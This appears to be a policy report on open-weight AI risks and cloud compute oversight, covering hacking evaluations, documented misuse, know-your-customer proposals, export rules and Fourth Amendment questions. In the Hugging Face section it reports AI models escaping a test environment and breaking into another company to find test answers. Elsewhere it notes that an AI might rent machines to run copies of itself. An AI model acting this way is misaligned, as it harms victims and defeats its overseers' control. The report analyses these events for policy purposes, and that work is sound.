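- In July, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.
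- In August, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both at writing exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its own index of hacking ability.
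- For general ability, Epoch AI estimated in May that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. CAISI put one leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October, came even closer. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of general ability.

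In the latest hacking results, from December 2026, the UK institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on the institute's new simulated networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model compromised the institute's most difficult network, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both compromised. The numbers are small and the networks had no staff defending them, so the results do not show that Kimi could break into a well-defended company.

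Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's testers still got no refusals on their hacking tasks and did not need to modify the model. Each successful attack cost about $42.

These results change the marginal-risk comparison. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, so most attackers could not have used it. Anyone can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well on these tests. The relevant closed models are those an attacker can use, and access to the most capable ones is increasingly restricted.

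The comparison also changes after each release. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro is available, another open model of similar ability adds little risk, because attackers can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that compared each new model only with the previous one could approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. It would also need to compare each model with an earlier baseline, such as the tools available before the first of those releases.

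### Documented misuse

Supporters of open weights want rules to respond to demonstrated harm, so the record of real misuse matters. The clearest evidence of misuse is sexual abuse imagery. People can adapt an open image model with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes some of the model's weights. They can train a LoRA on a few pictures using an ordinary computer and share it separately from the model. Mai and colleagues cite research that found public model-sharing sites hosted 35,000 variants that could produce non-consensual images of individuals.

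The total harm is large, but it is unclear how much comes from open models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, reported a 26,385% rise in AI-generated abuse videos between 2024 and 2025. Another report estimated that websites for "nudifying" pictures of real people receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Neither figure separates open models from closed ones. People who share such images rarely reveal how they made them, and investigators often cannot trace an image to a particular model.

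*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports a confirmed case of hacking in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells access to models on its own machines. If the attacker used that service, DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the account, so the case would provide little evidence about the danger of publishing weights.

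Other evidence shows interest or ability, but not actual harm. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards. The Firefox exploits and the attacks on simulated networks were laboratory demonstrations, which show what an attacker could do with an open model but not how many people have done it.

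The known cases probably understate the problem, because no outsider can search the records of a model running on a criminal's own computer. Policymakers who wait for demonstrated harm will therefore tend to notice misuse of open models later than misuse of closed ones.

### Whether restrictions would push users out of sight

A restriction may not meet Buytaert's second condition, that it must actually reduce the danger, if users move to places with less oversight. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open Weight Paradox* that if governments closed off open models without offering a supervised alternative, many users would turn to informal channels, foreign cloud providers and companies outside Western rules.

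He is particularly concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host the large public cloud data centres he considers, and only 30 of those countries offer the graphics chips that AI models commonly use. Organisations elsewhere can download a small open model and run it on ordinary servers. Without open models, they would have to send their data to a foreign company.

Gomes supports the prediction with evidence from similar restrictions. After the United States limited chip exports to China, smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. When the research company Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations prohibited.

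This evidence shows that some people evade restrictions, but not how many would do so if open models became harder to get. Smuggling does not mean that export controls failed, since they may have stopped many other sales. Employees who break a workplace rule tell us little about criminals, who have a stronger reason to avoid monitoring regardless of what the law allows.

Publishing weights also puts some activity beyond monitoring by cloud providers because, as Gomes himself notes, free programs let people run open models on home computers. A ban might drive a hospital from a supervised service to an unsupervised one, but it would not make a criminal who already runs a downloaded model at home any harder to monitor. The displacement argument is therefore strongest for legitimate users who would otherwise accept supervision.

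Gomes opposes restricting the publication of weights but wants more oversight of compute. He would build checks into chips to verify how people use large amounts of compute, while letting them share weights widely. He also thinks governments could subsidise monitored cloud services so that more users stay on them.

### Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

In July 2026 an automated AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The agent then stole login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

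Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Using their own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

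On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own closed models had carried out the attack. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had investigated the attack with the help of an open model.

Supporters of open weights repeated the story widely. The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders when they most need help. Hugging Face, however, says it is not an argument against such safeguards, and advises defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an attack. Developers of closed models could also give vetted defenders fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. That would not help a company that lacked such access when an attack began or could not send its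 data to an outside provider.

Hugging Face is also better equipped than most victims, with its own AI specialists and computers. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argues that once defenders have learned to block an attack, the same defences will work against huge numbers of later attempts. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

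In his Anthropic post replying to the July letter, Amodei also questions whether broad access favours defenders, especially in biology, where vaccines take years. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control, but he rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

The Firefox case is more favourable to defenders because Mozilla can fix a flaw once and send the update to hundreds of millions of people. Attackers still have an advantage in the days between publishing the fix and delivering it, and organisations that update slowly stay exposed for longer. A vaccine cannot be distributed like a software update. Prosecution is also less effective against a dangerous virus, because an arrest after its release would not stop it from spreading, whereas arresting a fraudster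 can stop them from finding more victims.

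## The case for identifying and checking those who rent compute

Supporters of compute monitoring want to control access to the machines that run AI models, because chips, unlike weights, cannot be copied. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, can be in only one place at a time, and needs electricity and cooling. Nvidia designs most of these chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, and a few large cloud providers own many of them. A government looking for people who rent a thousand chips at once could start with those providers' billing records, whereas finding every copy of Kimi K3 would require searching the world's hard drives.

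A cloud provider also keeps control of the chips it rents out, whereas a chipmaker cannot take back a chip it has sold. Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that this lets governments regulate cloud access more precisely than chip sales. A buyer in China can combine small purchases of chips into a large system that American officials never see. If the same buyer rents the chips over the internet, the provider knows how much computing power the buyer has used and can cut off access.

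People can support these checks and still want developers to publish weights, as Gomes does. Microsoft, which signed the July 2026 letter, had proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud providers three years earlier.

### Three aims that need different checks

Supporters want these checks for at least three reasons, and a rule that serves one aim may do nothing for another.

- Stopping rivals from training models. A government wants to keep foreign competitors, mainly Chinese companies, from building advanced AI on American chips. The provider has to find out where a customer has its headquarters and who owns it. Only large rentals matter.
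- Noticing dangerous training. A government wants to know when anyone, at home or abroad, trains a model powerful enough to be dangerous. The provider has to measure how much compute a customer uses and tell whether the customer is training a model. Again, only large rentals matter.
- Catching misuse of models that already exist. Someone downloads an open-weight model and rents machines to run it for extortion or fraud, or to fine-tune away its refusals. That person may live anywhere, and the rental may be small and look like thousands of lawful ones.

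Checks on training can still affect open-weight models, because a company that cannot get enough compute will publish weaker models or publish them later. But these checks cannot affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

Banks must verify their customers' identities, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. Egan and Heim propose that the US government give cloud providers similar duties towards customers who use very large amounts of compute. When they wrote, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

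Their scheme starts with a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer's rented chips perform. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total without looking at the customer's data or code. For example, a customer might rent 1,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training software typically gets about 40% of that speed. The total is about 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that American rules have often used to mark the most advanced models.

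The government would review the threshold regularly. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. The government could also raise the threshold as large rentals became common, to avoid burdening ordinary businesses.

Above the threshold, a provider would have to collect information about the customer, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and tell the government about any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile. The government would write those profiles and could order providers to refuse particular customers. Egan and Heim want the Commerce Department to design the scheme with the industry, run it, and seek similar rules in other countries.

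The scheme would help stop rivals from training models and detect dangerous training. It would do little about misuse of existing models, because Egan and Heim leave inference outside its scope. Someone who rented a few machines to run a downloaded model would stay far below the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest that governments might oversee inference in future, but do not say how.

They reject a complete ban on Chinese customers, which some members of Congress were proposing in 2023. They expect a ban would make American cloud providers lose business and push Chinese companies to build their own chips or rent elsewhere, where American officials would not see what they were doing. Under their scheme, a Chinese company could keep renting modest amounts of compute, and the government could bar providers from selling more than the threshold amount to companies on the Entity List.

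Identity checks might also stop an AI system from renting machines without permission. Egan and Heim mention that a system might try this, for example to run copies of itself. It would be harder if the provider required every customer to be a verified legal entity. The idea was speculative in 2023, three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Some of the largest AI developers run their own data centres, so no outside provider can check them. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might have to keep the same records about their internal use. A company reporting on itself would give the government weaker evidence than a separate business would.

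### Four roles for a cloud provider

The year after the know-your-customer proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described a wider set of tasks that cloud providers could take on. It compares providers with airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and divides the tasks into four "governance capacities". The table adds what each capacity could do about misuse of existing models.

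| Role | What the provider does | Use against misuse of existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data on its machines from theft and attack | Keeps thieves from copying a closed model's weights, which they could then pass on like open ones |
| Record keeper | Keeps general records, such as how much compute each customer uses | Helps investigators link an attack to a paying customer afterwards |
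| Verifier | Checks who the customer is and what kind of work the machines are doing | Makes false identities harder to use, but reveals little about the purpose of a small job |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off compute for customers who break the rules | Stops a rented machine once someone has identified the misuse |

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities as a separate task from keeping records. A provider can keep records without sending them anywhere until the law requires it.

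Heim and colleagues consider the four roles technically feasible because providers already collect much of the information these roles require. Every provider has billing details and basic data on how customers use its hardware, and could probably use them to estimate how much compute a job has used and whether the customer is training a model or running one, although customers may try to disguise their work. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data the customer trained on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which hides data even from the provider while the chips process it, might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

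These limits matter much more for detecting misuse than for detecting dangerous training, where the size of a training run already gives some warning. A customer who runs an open-weight model to answer a hospital's letters and one who runs it to write fraudulent emails both use the machines for inference, possibly in similar amounts. The provider could tell them apart only by knowing what the model was writing.

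Heim and colleagues also argue that the burden would be small, because the checks would apply only to customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a good argument for monitoring the training of leading models, but it does not apply to misuse. A government that wanted providers to catch criminals running downloaded models would have to lower the threshold until it covered ordinary companies, universities and hobbyists.

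The most capable developers also have close business ties with the providers that would check them. Microsoft partners with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and rent machines to it. A provider might hesitate to cut off a customer it partly owns. Heim and colleagues want the rules to apply even when the provider and the developer belong to the same company, so that a company could not escape them by calling its use internal.

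### The proposed rule of January 2024

The US government came close to requiring identity checks in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule for providers of "infrastructure as a service", the industry's term for renting out raw compute. The proposal combined two presidential orders with different aims.

President Trump had signed the older order, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021. It responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and moved on before investigators could identify them. To carry out the order, Commerce proposed that providers verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and find out who ultimately owned the account. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to do the same.

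President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report large training runs. Under the proposal, a provider would have to tell Commerce within 15 days if it learned that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order's definition covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

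The reporting duty was meant to expose dangerous training by foreigners, and would also have shown the government what its rivals were doing. The identity checks came closer than any later American rule to catching misuse of existing models. They applied to rentals of any size, so a foreign customer who rented one machine for a day would have had to prove their identity. But they did not cover Americans, and would not have shown providers what their customers were running. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to domestic customers, but only those using compute on the scale of the most advanced models.

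Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order stayed in force, so Commerce could still have required the identity checks, but no final rule appears to have followed.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to domestic customers too. The bill is best known for the safety duties it would have placed on developers, but it also covered anyone who operated a "computing cluster". It defined this as a set of machines joined by fast connections that could together perform at least 10²⁰ calculations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ calculations. In practice it would take about a month, because chips rarely run at full speed during training.

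The operator's duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used the machines, with dates and times
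- store the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the machines the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill was meant to help detect dangerous training, whoever was doing it. The shutdown duty was slightly broader because it also covered machines running finished models. But it applied only to customers with access to enormous amounts of compute, so it would not have covered someone running a downloaded model on a few rented chips.

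Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection mainly concerned the duties on developers, but it applies equally to the cluster checks. If he was right, the checks would need to cover smaller customers, and therefore many more of them. SB 53, the narrower AI safety law that Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no rule on cloud customers.

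### The export rule of November 2026

American chip controls left a gap for years. The US Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that a company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could therefore legally rent one in another country's data centre.

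The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mostly leaves the old interpretation in place and regulates the chips instead of the rental. A new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to move them within or between foreign countries, if the person doing so knows that they will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rule therefore treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

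Suppose an American exporter sells chips to a data centre in Japan and knows that the centre will rent a large share of them to a company in Shenzhen. The exporter needs a licence, and the Bureau will judge the application on its own facts. If the centre instead buys the chips for local customers and signs up the Shenzhen company a year later, the centre itself must apply for one, because the use of the chips has changed.

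The Bureau's main aim is to undermine the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced AI on American chips, though it also mentions running models for military and intelligence work, such as cyber-espionage. The rule does nothing to identify ordinary criminals. A fraud ring based outside the embargoed countries can rent as much compute as it can pay for, and one based inside them can rent small amounts.

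"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules, which is equivalent to several hundred leading chips. Morrison Foerster explain that this limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers" taken together. Data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Without this test, an operator could split one Chinese customer's chips between three buildings and stay below the limit in each. But an operator with many connected sites may exceed the limit by accident, so Morrison Foerster suggest that they consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

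TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold would apply to the total number of calculations a customer makes. A customer who stays under a TPP limit can therefore still reach a large total by using the chips for longer. The limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 40% of full speed, a Chinese company just below the limit could perform 10²⁵ calculations in a little over a year, enough to reach the European Union's threshold for "systemic risk". It would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The limit therefore keeps a company from training one of the largest models at a single site in any useful time, but a smaller model could still be capable and be released with open weights.

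Data centres that already served such customers above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from buying more American chips. Some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

The main exception covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The Bureau considers these systems harmless to national security. The exception lets Chinese shopping and video companies keep renting compute for an important part of their business. It also makes enforcement harder, because a company can recommend videos and train a language model on the same kind of chip. An operator that relies on the exception has to know what its customer is doing, but if it rents out only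 raw compute, it may have little evidence beyond what the customer tells it.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The exemption covers only the licence for the destination, so an American company that ships chips to its own data centre in Malaysia would still have to consider the remote-access rule before renting a large share of them to a Chinese firm.

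### Bills to cover the rental itself

The November rule deals much less with chips that never leave the United States. The Bureau describes the rule's target as overseas data centres. An American provider that installs chips in Virginia and rents them to a company in Beijing has exported neither the hardware nor, in Commerce's long-standing view, the computing power.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would give Commerce clear power over such rentals. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let Commerce regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Commerce could then require a licence for the rental itself, wherever the chips were.

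The Senate appears not to have voted on the bill, which would also need the president's signature. The Senate version's sponsors are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises companies to expect closer scrutiny of foreign cloud customers and to prepare to verify their identities and document individual transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, likewise expects that carrying out the bill would require stricter know-your-customer checks.

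Like the November rule, the bill is mainly meant to stop rivals from training models, but its wording covers remote access by foreign persons in general. Commerce could in principle use the bill's powers to require checks on smaller foreign customers too, as it proposed in 2024, but not on Americans.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced a more modest proposal on 26 June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that their Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse of their services. Gottheimer and Moolenaar present it as a way to stop China from renting chips it cannot buy. The bill might also alert the department to some criminal misuse, but only if a provider noticed it and chose to report it.

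### Whether customers can go abroad

A common objection is that checks in one country will send customers to another. Chinese companies have already done this. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under American trade restrictions, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for customers who want to avoid chip controls.

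Moonshot faces an allegation involving advanced American chips in Thailand. Even if Moonshot used them, the legality would depend on how it got access. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever that company wanted to install them. Renting time on chips that a Thai company owned was much less clearly restricted before November 2026. The Bureau's new rule includes statements about the legality of earlier rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls those statements "contestable".

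Supporters of the controls reply that American rules still apply to chips abroad. The November rule applies to covered chips anywhere in the world, even if their current owner had no part in the original sale. A company also cannot avoid it by building the chips into a foreign-made server. American export rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but the Bureau allows no such exemption here. A data centre in Thailand or Brazil that breaks the rule risks losing its supply of American chips, and few operators could easily replace Nvidia as a supplier.

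The Bureau also says it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, require licences for more chip exports to them or downgrade their status under American export rules. This gives foreign governments a reason to cooperate, but they may resent being told whom their data centres can serve. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that American oversight of cloud providers could make foreign public bodies less willing to use those providers. They consider international cooperation essential, because AI companies could otherwise move their work to places with weaker rules.

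This reply is fairly convincing for large training runs on American chips. A foreign data centre with thousands of these chips is expensive and visible, and it depends on future deliveries. The reply is weaker where the chips are not American. If Chinese manufacturers can supply enough good chips, Chinese companies will not need to rent abroad, and the United States will lose the information and influence that Egan and Heim hoped to keep by allowing some access. The reply is weaker still for chips already in foreign data centres, because the Bureau has to find out who is using them over the internet.

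For someone who wants to misuse an existing model, going abroad is easier. They need only a provider that asks few questions and has a handful of chips. The November rule gives such a provider no reason to refuse them, since neither the customer nor the amount of compute would bring the rental under the rule.

### Whether customers can use fronts

A customer can also stay with an American provider and let someone else open the account. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had spent about 200,000 yuan, or $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account to use Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. The United States required a licence to export those chips to China. The university went through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. Reuters found the purchase in public tender documents, along with others from Chinese universities and research institutes seeking restricted American technology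 through the cloud. Renting the chips was legal, and Amazon said it complied with American law.

The university published its purchase because no rule forbade it, so the case, though often cited as evasion, is not evidence of how well identity checks would work. It does show how easily a provider can lose track of who is using its compute. Amazon's direct customer was apparently the intermediary, so a check that stopped there would have missed the university. The 2024 proposal already addressed this problem by requiring foreign resellers to verify their own customers.

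The November rule would probably not affect a purchase like this one. At Amazon's list price of about $98 an hour, $28,000 would have rented one machine with eight H100 chips for about 12 days. The machine's performance is far below 12 million TPP, and 12 days on it is far too little to train a leading model. Ignoring such a small rental makes sense if the aim is to stop rivals. But it is ample time to fine-tune many open-weight models, so a government that wanted to catch misuse could not ignore it.

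For larger rentals, the November rule is meant to cover restricted companies that rent through fronts. It applies to compute provided "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly, and requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership. A data centre that rents to a new company in Singapore must therefore ask who controls it. The licence duty depends on what the exporter or operator knows, but American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and lets officials infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. An operator should be suspicious of a two-month-old company with no products that wants 2,000 chips.

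Banks' experience suggests that such checks make fronts more expensive but don't eliminate them, since criminals still open accounts through shell companies and strangers they pay. A front that rents enough compute to train an advanced model has to explain payments of millions of dollars, often over months, which gives the provider time to notice something wrong. But a front renting eight chips for a week needs only a plausible name and a working payment card.

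### Whether customers can split their orders

Customers could also split a large job among several providers, keeping each share below the threshold. Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with each other and with the government to detect this. Competing providers may fear that sharing customer information would break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what they may share.

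Splitting is technically harder when the job is training, because the chips have to combine their results repeatedly. Developers usually put them close together with very fast connections. Training over ordinary internet links is slower and more complicated, but possible. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model on machines spread across three continents. That model was far smaller than Kimi K3, but better methods would make splitting more useful and thresholds less reliable.

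The linked-data-centre test in the November rule covers part of this problem. It clearly applies to an operator that connects its own sites into one system. It is less clear whether it applies when a customer rents from two unrelated operators, stays below 12 million TPP at each, and uses its own software to make the machines work together. The operators might not know about each other. The Bureau is taking comments on the rule until January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to address how it adds up compute across sites.

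Inference is much easier to split across machines than training. A model can answer one request on a machine in Ohio and the next on an unconnected machine in Finland. Someone running a scam with an open-weight model could put a copy of the weights with each of ten providers. If one provider closed the account, the other nine copies would keep running.

Identity checks could still help investigators who traced one of those machines after a crime, because the provider would have a verified name and a payment record. That was the original reason for the 2021 order. The checks would help less if the offender had broken into someone else's cloud account, a common way for criminals to get free computing power, because the provider's records would then lead investigators to another victim.

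## The case against making cloud providers watch their customers

American proposals on cloud computing mostly concern who rents compute and how much, but to catch someone using a downloaded model for fraud, a provider would often have to know what the model was writing. Opponents of compute monitoring object most to this. Cloud machines hold hospitals' patient records, law firms' case files and journalists' notes from confidential sources. They also hold the work of the provider's own rivals, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models and also rent chips to other companies that develop them. A provider cannot tell which customers are misusing a model without inspecting their work, so a duty to monitor would expose every customer's work to find a few offenders.

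The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, responded to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It argued that providers have no business knowing how customers use their machines for legitimate purposes, and that customers don't want providers reporting trade secrets to the US government.

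### What cloud providers promise

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) examines whether the US Constitution would allow such monitoring. Lu starts with what the three largest cloud providers tell their customers. All three offer encryption and confidential computing, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the encryption keys so the company cannot read the stored data.

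Cloud providers also promise in their contracts and policies to limit their access to customer data. Amazon says it does not access or use customers' content without their consent, and discloses it only to comply with the law or a binding government order. Microsoft blocks its staff from accessing customer data by default, and says it does not build backdoors or give any government its encryption keys. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

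These promises have limits. Amazon and Google forbid illegal use of their services, and Amazon reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. Because Amazon makes an exception for legal demands, a monitoring law would not necessarily break its contracts, but customers would still lose much of the privacy they thought they were paying for.

### When a provider becomes an agent of the government

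The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police investigating a crime generally need a warrant. It doesn't restrict private companies acting on their own, so Amazon does not breach it by searching a customer's files for its own reasons and giving the police what it finds. But if the government makes Amazon search, a court may treat the company as a government agent, and the search would then have to meet the same standard as a police search.

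The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a private company's search counts as a government search, so lower courts use their own. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own interests. Others ask whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled the search, or whether the two cooperated.

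Lu draws on cases about child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online platforms to report such material if they discover it, but not to search for it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it compared users' files with digital fingerprints of known images, because no law required it to do so. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform.

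Lu thinks the 2024 Commerce proposal would have passed the same test, because it required providers to report only the training runs they knew about. A law that ordered them to search customers' data or models would be harder to defend. Providers could say they were enforcing their own rules against illegal use, but a court might not believe them if they began searching only when the law required it.

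After a company lawfully searches a customer's files, officials may not search further than it did without a warrant. If software flags files as evidence of misuse and no employee opens them, an officer who opens them may learn something the company did not know. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officers may do this without a warrant. In cases involving abuse images, two have ruled against the government and two in its favour. A provider that wants its evidence to be admissible in court therefore has a reason to let employees read flagged material first, which means more people see the customer's private work.

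### Whether customers can expect privacy

A Fourth Amendment search occurs when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society considers reasonable. Customers who encrypt their data clearly expect privacy. Lu argues that this expectation is reasonable because encrypting data is like locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as a sign that the contents are private.

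The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment had not historically protected. Lu cites the reply that general knowledge might let someone translate a letter, but not work out a modern encryption key. She also points to later Supreme Court decisions that took account of how people use technology. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, partly because phones hold so much private information. When Lu wrote, courts had not settled the question for data in the cloud.

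Cloud customers are also subject to the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court developed it in the 1970s in cases about bank records and the telephone numbers people dialled. Lu expects it to cover customers' payment details, how much compute they bought and the provider's usage logs, because providers use these records in their ordinary business. She does not expect it to cover encrypted content.

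The Supreme Court's later decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) strengthens the second half of this argument. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. The records helped identify Okello Chatrie. The government argued that he had no right to complain of a search because he had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The Court disagreed, comparing the records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

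WilmerHale, a law firm that advises technology companies on police demands, says in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) that the reasoning could protect a broad range of personal data in the cloud. But the firm stresses that the two cases from the 1970s remain good law, so billing records are probably still unprotected.

It is less certain how *Chatrie* applies to rented AI chips. The majority reasoned that phones have become indispensable and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". A court might find that a company renting a machine with eight AI chips made a freer choice. But the documents and models on that machine are much more like a user's private files than a bank's records.

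The Fourth Amendment may also offer little protection to many of the foreigners whom the 2024 proposal targeted. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. A foreign company with data on a server in Virginia has a better argument but could still lose.

### Whether terms of service count as consent

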